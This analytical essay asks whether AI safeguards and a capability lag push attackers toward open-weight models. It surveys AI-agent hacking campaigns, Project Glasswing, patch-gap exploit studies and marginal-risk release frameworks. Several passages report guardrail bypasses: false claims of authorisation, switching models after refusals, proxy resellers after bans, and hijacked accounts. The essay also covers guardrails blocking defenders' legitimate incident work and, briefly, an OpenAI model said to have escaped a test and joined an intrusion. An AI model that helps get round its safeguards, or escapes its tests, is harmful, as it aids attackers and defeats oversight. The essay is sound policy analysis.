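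In August, the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had stolen data from an Asian government over four days in July. The Financial Times identified the victim as Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware, Dream couldn't determine which model the hackers used, though CyberScoop wrote that they used open-source AI models. The open-source parts Dream identified were Hermes and OpenClaw, programs that let a language model carry out long tasks. Both can work with a closed model, so their use doesn't show that the hackers used an open-weight one.

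Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files from the operation, which used up to eight agents at once and yielded more than 2,500 personnel records. The files show that the operators got round the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test. The model therefore had some safeguards, which is consistent with either an open-weight or a closed model.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack in July that combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw. The ministry's statement is good evidence that the attack happened, but it doesn't help identify the model.

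### Attackers who keep using closed models

Many of the best-known cases involve Claude. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than half a million dollars. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) notes that Anthropic stopped this attacker only after the harm was done. Later that year Anthropic disclosed that hackers linked to China, a group it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets (OSS Malta, *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*). Open-weight models were further behind in hacking then than they are now, so these attackers had a practical reason to prefer Claude.

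That reason is weaker in 2026, but attackers still use Claude. In October CrowdStrike described four hacking groups active between May and August, working in Chinese, Russian, Indonesian, and a mixture of Spanish and English. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's article, the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. The Spanish-and-English group used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to compromise at least 15 organisations in Argentina's health sector.

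AISI found that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are about equally good at short hacking problems and that DeepSeek's model is far cheaper. A group worried mainly about refusals or price could therefore have dropped Claude. This group kept it, probably because Claude is better at long attacks, and had one Claude Code agent direct the attack while another agent carried out the steps.

All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to have authorisation for the work. They used several models, partly because some have weaker guardrails than others. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told WIRED that guardrails differ even between models from the same company. If one Claude model refuses a request, an attacker might therefore try another Claude model before moving to an open-weight one.

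Attackers, like other customers, avoid paying for a stronger model than a task needs, according to Meyers in NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. The groups used older models in almost all cases, and they relied on well-known security weaknesses and no new exploits. Open-weight models don't have to match the best closed models to be useful for such attacks, so a lag of several months gives little protection.

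According to The Geek's *CyberCartel использовала Claude и Grok для атак на более чем 400 организаций*, another group, CyberCartel, did switch between Claude, Grok and an agent from Moonshot when one refused, in attacks on more than 400 organisations in Latin America. The switches could include moves from Claude to Moonshot's agent, but they could equally be from Claude to Grok, which are both closed. The account is third-hand, since The Geek relies on Tom's Hardware for research by the security firm Straiker. Anthropic has blocked the group's access to Claude, but Straiker had not managed to reach Moonshot.

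Some reports of attackers using open and closed models together are ambiguous. Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who paired DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Code in attacks on Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Claude Code can run other companies' models, as it did in Iozzo's tests, so the hackers may have used Anthropic's program without using a Claude model.

### Getting round a ban

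An attacker who loses an account on a closed model doesn't have to switch to an open-weight one. The Chinese-speaking group that CrowdStrike described reached Claude through a proxy service in China, and the hacker in Zhuhai also used a proxy. The resellers that Anthropic accused of helping Chinese developers distil Claude replaced banned accounts with new ones. If an attacker can get a new account through a reseller, a ban gives them little reason to switch models.

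Other malicious users use other people's accounts, which CrowdStrike calls LLMjacking. In one case in May, an intruder took over an account at a cloud provider and applied for access to the provider's AI models, according to SiliconANGLE. The campaign sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, according to CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report (2026). The account's owner would get the bill, so the attacker would save no money by using a cheap open-weight model instead. Any ban would also affect the owner first.

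Bans may matter more in biology, where fewer people have the skills and a project takes longer. The people Anthropic banned over possible work on biological weapons may have given up or carried on with an open-weight model. Anthropic wouldn't know which, because its records end when the account closes.

### A defender that switched

In the best-documented case of a user switching models after a refusal, the user was the victim of an attack. Hugging Face was investigating the July 2026 break-in to its systems, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that its security team first tried Claude Opus and Fable. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company as saying that the work required submitting large amounts of real attack material, which the providers' guardrails blocked. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and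 finished the investigation, which covered more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, according to SC Media.

This case has all three steps in the right order. Running the model privately also kept the attacker's data and Hugging Face's stolen passwords away from other companies, but that can't have been the main reason for the switch, because the team had started with commercial services. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a model ready to run themselves.

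Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because distributing open-weight models is its business. It was also in a hurry and had to show the models real attack data, which a filter can easily mistake for an attack. An attacker has more freedom to reword a request or invent a harmless purpose. These differences may partly explain why the clearest example of switching comes from a defender.

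Other defenders have had the same problem. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are forcing security companies to use several models and to host open-weight ones themselves. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, claimed Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to handle. The claim is unverified. Sacks made it about a week before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights, so whoever used the model presumably did so through Moonshot's service.

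These cases show that refusals can lead people to switch to open-weight models when they seriously hinder their work, but not how often attackers are hindered that much.

### Why private use stays hidden

Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own users' records, so their threat reports describe many cases of people misusing Claude and ChatGPT. Nobody has such records for open-weight models run on private computers. A count of published cases will therefore understate how popular open-weight models are with attackers.

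The effect can be very large. Let s be the share of malicious users who run open weights privately. Let a be the chance that someone discovers a user of a closed model, and b the chance that someone discovers a private user of an open-weight one. Open-weight users then make up this share of the known cases:

sb / (sb + (1 − s)a).

Suppose malicious users are evenly divided between open-weight and closed models, so s is 0.5, and the chance of discovery is 20% for closed models (a) and 1% for open-weight ones (b). Open-weight models would then account for about 5% of known cases, even though half of malicious users ran them. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

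The victim usually can't identify the model either. Hugging Face first described its intruder as an unknown language model, and the public learned what it was only because OpenAI came forward. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the intruders were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. If someone had run the same attack with downloaded weights, no company could have come forward to identify the model.

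In November, the security company Kaspersky described another campaign, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security doesn't name the model but reports that it ran on the attackers' own server. If so, the attackers had the model's weights, which would make this a rare observed case of private use. But the wording may just mean that the server ran software that sent requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

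Evidence from attackers' own machines avoids some of the bias, because finding it doesn't depend on a provider's records. CrowdStrike could study its four groups, which used mostly Claude, because they had left their systems open to the internet. The attacker of the South Korean banks used Claude agents and left directories open. The hacker in Zhuhai, who used DeepSeek to run the AI attacks, was exposed when the AI agent started a file server in the wrong folder. Dream found an archive from the operation against Taiwan online, but couldn't identify the model used. These seven operations are better evidence than any provider's report that closed models are still popular with attackers.

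People who leave a server open are still a small and careless sample, and someone cautious enough to run a model privately is probably less likely to be among them. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers, so it doesn't rely on providers either. But the study is about cloud-based AI such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so it can't show how many attackers use something else.

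### What the record supports

The main cases can be compared with the three steps that would show a switch.

| Case | Tried a closed model | Met a refusal or ban | Continued on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Zhuhai | yes | yes, from OpenAI | used DeepSeek, but the order is unknown |
| VAPOR PANDA | unknown | unknown | used mostly DeepSeek |
| Attack on Taiwan | unknown | unknown | unknown |
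| CrowdStrike's four groups | yes | got past the safeguards | used mostly Claude, with some DeepSeek |
| CyberCartel | yes | yes | used a Moonshot agent, but the order is unknown |
| Hugging Face (defender) | yes | yes | yes, GLM-5.2 |

Attackers use open-weight models in serious operations, often alongside closed ones. Two cases suggest that refusals affect which model attackers choose, but neither proves that a refusal made an attacker switch from a closed model to an open-weight one. None of the cases clearly involves an attacker running downloaded weights in private. Attacks by AI agents are increasing fast. CrowdStrike counted about 45 in September and 126 in October up to the time of its report, but did not break these figures down by model.

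Many attackers have had little reason to leave Claude, because a false claim of authorisation or a reseller's account was enough to keep using it. Their use of Claude therefore doesn't show that they don't want open-weight models. Better safeguards on closed models would give them a stronger reason to switch. Many could switch without losing much capability, since open-weight models have largely matched the older models these attackers already use. How long safeguards last would then depend more on the lag than it does now, when many attackers can get past the safeguards without waiting for an open-weight model to catch up.

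## The case of Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for 143 days, from April 7 to August 28, 2026, before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which writes complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview does. During that time Anthropic controlled who could use its model, and it chose defenders. Their work in those months and the events of the autumn are the closest thing there is to a test of what a lag achieves.

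### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic calls the partners' work Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. By May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 400 of these and 1,600 lesser bugs. Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws the partners had fixed.

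It did give figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read these projects' code, and much of the internet relies on them.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
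| Fixed | 75 |

So maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the serious flaws they knew of. The rows aren't exact subsets of one another, because 175 of the 530 reports went out unchecked at maintainers' request. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts flaws of every severity and found that 97 of the 1,596 reported had been fixed, or about 6%.

Most of the delay comes from human work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check that no fix exists and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design the fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. As of May 22, Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed serious flaws to anyone.

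The security expert Bruce Schneier found the numbers suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he complains that almost nothing has been patched and that Anthropic won't release details. Anthropic says that it follows the industry custom of giving maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and that it probably misses some fixes made without an announcement. When Schneier wrote on June 8, that period was still running for any flaw reported after March 10. His complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because outsiders had to take most of the ten thousand flaws on trust.

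Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that a single release of its browser, Firefox 150, fixed 271 bugs found with the model. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger 180 of them. Some bugs were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

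Some of this was possible without a restricted model. Mozilla's monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, when the search relied on models such as Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use. Mozilla also credits the software it built around the models to run test cases and discard false alarms. Few organisations resemble Mozilla, which owns its code, pays its engineers and can send updates straight to users.

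### Whether the fixes arrived in time

Firefox downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them, so most of Mozilla's fixes presumably reached users within weeks. For open-source projects, Anthropic counted the fixes that maintainers had made, not the fixes that users had installed.

There was little time to patch flaws before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites an industry report which found that organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing a patch. If a maintainer first takes the full 90 days to write the fix, the total is 133 days. On this rough estimate, only flaws reported by April 17, in the first ten days of Mythos Preview's restricted release, would have been patched at half of organisations before the weights came out. Anthropic puts the average time to patch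 a serious flaw at two weeks. Using that figure instead of 90 days, the total is 57 days and the cut-off moves to the start of July. In both cases, the other half of organisations would take longer.

A September post on the software blog jyn.dev makes the same point about deployment. A patched version of Linux doesn't help a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012, and critical systems often need a site visit or a carefully staged update. The post argues that Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, were running out of time because Z.ai had also published GLM-5.3-Flash, which runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000. It also predicts, based largely on benchmark scores for the bigger model, that people will be able to point the small model at the open internet and have it break into real services.

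### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when users have it. During that time, the fix helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed instead of searching the whole program for an unknown flaw.

With open-source software there are often two waits, one for the developer to put the published fix into a release and one for users to install it. If the whole gap lasts g days and an attacker needs e days to turn the fix into an exploit, users are exposed for

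g − e

days, or not at all if e is larger. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. An organisation that took 43 days to install it was safe with 16 days to spare. If the exploit had taken two days, the same organisation would have been exposed for 41.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how far models shorten e in a study for Anthropic, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. An N-day is a flaw that already has a public fix. They gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs web pages' code. Those fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before the release containing them. The model wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had written eight after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, wrote two. For Windows, whose source code is secret, Mythos Preview turned eight of 21 fixes into exploits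 that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Even a well-run Windows fleet typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of its devices.

The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own. In the full browser, an attacker who takes over that engine is still inside an isolated process and normally needs another flaw to get out. Xiao and colleagues also note that a real campaign has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

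### Epoch AI's Firefox study

In October, Epoch AI published a test of GLM-5.3 on the whole Firefox browser, described in the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The researchers told the model which version to attack and let it read the public code changes made since that version's release. The model had to work out which changes were security fixes, choose the useful ones and build a complete attack. It succeeded on all six releases between September 17 and October 26, taking 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 each time. If someone had opened a prepared web page in the vulnerable version, the attacker could have read files on their computer.

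This happened five months after Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws using a model of similar skill. Those fixes were still worth making, but programmers keep repairing old code and writing new code, and every published repair starts another patch gap. A large clean-up therefore gives attackers more hints for a while. Mozilla has shortened the wait by releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, according to Xiao and colleagues. But if an exploit takes 48 hours to build, attackers still have five days to use it during a seven-day wait.

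The six successes are not fully independent, because each attack also needed a way out of the isolated process, and according to the Russian report the model found it through the same unpublished flaw each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159, released on October 27, after hearing from Epoch AI. Published fixes supplied only part of each attack, so repeating the attacks would require another unpublished flaw or a suitable published one. The same approach failed on Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of attempts, though a better model might succeed.

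Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* cautions that the experiment took place in a specially prepared environment and doesn't show that any user could repeat it. The $1,000 covers computing, so a newcomer would also have to build that environment. An attacker would also have to lure people to the page. None of these obstacles looks very large for a competent criminal group, though. Epoch AI's result is strong evidence that public weights are now enough for a kind of attack that used to require scarce experts.

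### Black October

About eight weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so many serious security problems surfaced at once that people in the industry called the month "Black October". The worst concerned PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language can be identified. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that on October 20, PHP's maintainers announced that they would release an emergency update for two critical flaws that an attacker could use to take over a web server.

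The maintainers gave 18 hours' notice so that website owners could prepare. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that details leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due, after someone accidentally released a video of the attack. A security company then published its own fix six hours early. Governments told organisations to take PHP sites offline until they could install the update, and Cloudflare later detected millions of attempted attacks.

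Within two days, GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, fixed a flaw rated ten out of ten for severity, and Oracle fixed one in Java rated 9.1. An Indian company, eMudhra, turned out to have issued weak encryption keys, including one that was just the number 4. Microsoft released its largest update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws.

Most of the known discoverers were defenders. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the firm Calif and Google's Wiz found the PHP flaws independently. Calif used OpenAI's models in an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and Wiz used in-house models. Claude apparently helped find many of Microsoft's flaws. Hindustan Times reports that AI was "possibly" involved in finding the weak keys and "probably" in the GitLab and Java cases, but doesn't identify a model. On this evidence, closed models found the PHP flaws and probably many of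 the others, and nothing points to GLM-5.3.

It is much less clear which models attackers used. After the leak, people used AI to work out how the PHP attack operated, but a simple demonstration that anyone could copy without a strong model was soon circulating. The Costa Rica News also reported that a cloud company detected one attempted attack on October 17, four days before the patch. Someone outside the two teams may have found the flaw independently, or news of it may have spread earlier than anyone realised.

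Some incidents have nothing to do with the weights. The wave described in the Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* includes an April-to-July intrusion at the maker of the backup program AOMEI Backupper. The article also points out that a newly disclosed flaw is not an attack. Google's researchers found that AI had doubled the monthly number of disclosed flaws in 2026, but that rise is partly good news if defenders find most of the flaws.

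UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks it will no longer be possible to fix every bug, and that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, warns there won't be time to patch critical infrastructure. Both companies offer tools for finding such bugs, which may give them a reason to stress the danger, but their pessimism is consistent with the figures from May.

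### What turned up in November

On November 17, Google's threat researchers described a tool they had found on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the tool compared website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them at sites that had not yet updated, without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google said it had not seen attackers do this with AI before.

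The software used several language models, some of them running on the operator's own computers. Those local models must have been open-weight, unless someone had stolen their weights, so this is the clearest sign so far of attackers running downloaded models in private. But the coverage doesn't identify the models or show which of them wrote the exploits. A closed model might have written them, while a small local one sorted through the code changes.

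Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits* describes an earlier example from the same research. In September, attackers used language models to turn patches for PaperCut, a print management program, into working attacks. They may have used GLM-5.3, whose weights had been released a few weeks earlier, but they could also have used hosted models, since Google found underground services reselling stolen access to them. By late November, there was good evidence that criminals were using AI to exploit the patch gap, but the evidence on whether they needed open weights was weak.

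### Lambert's argument

In early October, before the PHP flaws became public, Nathan Lambert of Ai2 argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public sign that much had changed. He thought an open Mythos would have caused more incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than suddenly raising the risk. In his view, people who warned of disaster had made a testable prediction that looked wrong.

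Lambert returned to the claim on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Critics had told him that nobody serious predicted a true disaster, so he quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, and Anthropic, which wrote that the fallout could be severe. He mostly stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it. He concedes that he should have defined "fine", that the word may not suit an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and that some people in AI safety deserve more credit for describing this reasonably. He takes Epoch AI's Firefox study as a sign that several things have to go right for an attacker before anyone is harmed.

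The argument is weakest where it uses September to infer what would have happened in April. When GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had already had Mythos Preview for almost five months. If Mythos Preview had been released with open weights on April 7, Firefox would still have had the 271 flaws. Lambert's view predicts a quiet September, but September would also have been quiet if the lag had given defenders enough time to fix flaws. A month is also a short time for attackers to adopt a new model and for victims to notice attacks, and Anthropic said only "could be severe", which one quiet month can't refute.

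The figures on fixes support Lambert's argument more than he seems to notice. If most of the serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found were still unfixed in late May, and many organisations take over a month to install a fix, much of the world's software may have been almost as exposed in September as in April. Since there was no collapse, that would suggest something other than patching was holding attackers back, such as the effort of running a campaign or a shortage of people who wanted to run one.

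Lambert also thinks open models provide balance, since defenders get them too. An open-weight Mythos would have been available to every security team in April, when only Anthropic's partners had it. Companies with engineers to spare would have benefited. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. But an open release would have done little for volunteer projects, because their maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and it would also have helped attackers exploit the flaws in those projects.

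### Why the case can't settle cause

Several other changes that autumn could each raise the number of disclosures in October, even if nobody downloaded GLM-5.3. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, and jyn.dev lists Astra's score on ExploitBench as 100%, nearly double GLM-5.3's. Organised searches for flaws were also expanding, and Glasswing eventually added about 150 organisations.

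The 90-day disclosure custom also makes the timing harder to interpret. A flaw reported on July 23 reaches its deadline on October 21, so part of an October wave may come from searches that began before the weights were public. Attackers were also getting faster before 2026. The Costa Rica News cites figures showing that the time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to seven in 2025. GLM-5.3's release is itself an uncertain starting point, because SecureWorld reported in June that GLM-5.2 already performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on narrow bug-finding tasks.

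The same difficulty applies to estimating the damage that the lag prevented. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April, or if GLM-5.3's had not been public in September. Comparing attacks on different programs would be more informative than arguing over dates. If the lag protected people, attackers using models like GLM-5.3 should have had less success against programs that Glasswing's partners had searched and repaired than against similar programs nobody had searched. That comparison would need care, because Glasswing concentrated on the most widely used software, which is also what attackers most want to break.

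## How developers justify open releases by what is already open

For most open releases, the developer can point out that people could already download something nearly as capable. GLM-5.3 was an exception, because no other open-weight model came close to it at writing exploits when Z.ai published it. The developer can then argue that a release is acceptable if its marginal risk is small, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already allow. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Marginal risk is a reasonable test for one release, but many releases can each pass it and together still take open-weight models from harmless to dangerous.

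### The academic version

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for judging marginal risk, meaning the extra risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already create. For example, a model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little risk. Most of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities and non-profits, and a few worked at companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

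The method has six steps. One of the paper's own examples is the use of AI to find security flaws automatically:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. In this case, lone hackers, small groups or states search programs for flaws to attack.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Attackers had automated tools for this long before language models.
3. List the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools, pay outsiders to report flaws, and protect systems in layers so that one flaw isn't enough.
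4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. They can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The main one was that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

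"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models," a February 2024 paper, concluded that open models added little to the risk of attackers automatically finding software vulnerabilities, compared with closed models and existing tools. It reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because people were already fine-tuning open image models to depict particular victims, and many of those models could run on a phone or laptop.

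The answer to step four is out of date, since attackers have used open-weight models in serious operations. The assumption in step six has held up better. For almost five months, Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a stronger model than attackers could download, though many maintainers couldn't keep up with the flaws it found.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped steps or only partly completed them. They stress that this doesn't make those studies wrong. A developer in a hurry could still mistake "nobody has shown a marginal risk" for "there is no marginal risk", and it can't recall open weights after releasing them. Kapoor and colleagues say the method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

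The choice of baseline matters most. In step two, the baseline is a world without open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarises a related policy brief in which the two baselines are closed models and pre-existing technologies. Developers, however, often compare a new model with existing open models. This is a legitimate use of the idea, since Kapoor and colleagues allow for other reference points, but the baseline then rises with every release.

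### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to High capability in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The first question uses a fixed threshold, and only the second is about marginal risk.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b for misuse, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero with no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material,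 including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by OpenAI's closed model o3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

They compared the biology version with o3 and three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Compared with open-weight rivals | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | about level with Kimi K2 | one point better |
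| Errors in published laboratory protocols | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | worse |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | no clear difference | worse |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | clearly better | worse |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 | about level |

The model card ranks o3 first even on the test of practical knowledge, so the one-point lead means little. On published protocols, every model scored below the median human expert's 42%.

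In hacking, the trained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. No model completed any of five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues compared its hacking only with o3's, so they didn't measure how much gpt-oss added to open models' hacking ability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b fell short of High in both fields, and the company released it.

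The biology comparison gave gpt-oss an advantage over rival models, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. Wallace and colleagues didn't train the rivals for misuse, and ran them without web search on OpenAI's own tests. With the same treatment as gpt-oss, the rivals would probably have scored higher, making gpt-oss look like a smaller advance or none.

But scores don't measure how easy a model is to run. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b. If a small open model matches a large one that is already open, the best open score stays the same, but many more people can use the capability privately. Wallace and colleagues mention that their scores might miss ease of use, and they trained only gpt-oss-120b for misuse.

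### The baseline moved during the study

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, which ran its own assessment, found that the version of gpt-oss trained for misuse was generally better than R1 and less reliable than o3. After Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI added both to its comparison and found them competitive with its own model. SecureBio had finished its assessment by then, so this finding comes only from OpenAI.

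The same gpt-oss model went from a modest advance on the open frontier to almost none because two other companies released open models first. A marginal-risk test is supposed to work this way, but a developer whose model fails it can wait a few weeks and try again.

OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They saw an early draft and unpublished details, and had an hour to question the people who did the work. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. For instance, it added training data on finding errors in protocols and a new test with material that isn't online.

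One of the three urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected bears directly on marginal risk. The reviewers wanted a combined score that would show how far open models could fill the gaps where closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that the score would reveal little because closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a fair answer about those questions, but answering what closed models refuse is one of the main ways an open-weight model could help an attacker, and the study couldn't measure it.

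gpt-oss passed the fixed test, so OpenAI didn't have to justify the release by the marginal test alone. A harder case would be a model that reached High when an equally capable one was already public.

### What the companies' frameworks compare with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated April 15, 2025) uses a fixed baseline for biology. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help compared with "tools available in 2021", so a new model can be High even if similar models are already free to download. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of the company's approach.

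Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, uses two different baselines. An outcome is within its scope only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't achieve it with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task without AI, 40% with last year's open model and 42% with the new one. The new model adds 32 percentage points against the first baseline but only two against the second. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used the first, stricter baseline, since it blocked AI tools for the control group.

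Meta has closed one gap in its rules, which could exempt a model if an equally capable one already existed. According to the change log, the test in the previous version, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, was mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model could hardly meet that test if an equally good one was available elsewhere, so the marginal-risk argument was built into the wording. The test in the 2026 version is whether a model would "substantially contribute", which two equally capable models can both do. The old framework also covered only models that surpassed the most advanced ones, not those that matched them. The new one can include a model as advanced as one that Meta has already judged dangerous.

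The consequences became milder at the same time. For a high-risk model, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Meta says that when it considers publishing weights, it will account for attackers who can fine-tune the model, so the mitigations would have to survive fine-tuning. Few known safeguards do, so the framework should rule out most high-risk open releases if Meta applies it strictly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day before the new framework's date, cites sources who say Meta wants to ensure open versions of its next models don't add new levels of safety risk. It isn't clear which baseline they meant.

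| Test | What the model has to add to | When the baseline rises |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues' definition | closed models or older technology | as those improve |
| OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss | the best open-weight models | with each better open release |
| OpenAI's High threshold in biology | tools available in 2021 | never |
| Meta's "net new" criterion | existing tools without general-purpose AI | slowly |
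| Meta's uplift studies | existing resources, including AI models | with each better model |

### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds to what is already open, because a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or beyond without any single large jump.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous skill, and developers consider a release marginal if it adds no more than 5 points to the best open score. If the starting score is s and each release may add d points, the best score after n releases can be as high as

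s + nd.

Six releases of 5 points each can therefore raise it from 40 to 70. If 65 is enough for a novice to do serious harm, the fifth release reaches that level, and its developer can truthfully say that it added only 5 points to what people could already download.

A five-point increase from one open model to the next is realistic, since gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. A stricter rule wouldn't fully solve the problem. Some of the tests have margins of error several points wide, so even a developer that allowed no increase could miss a small one, and small increases also add up.

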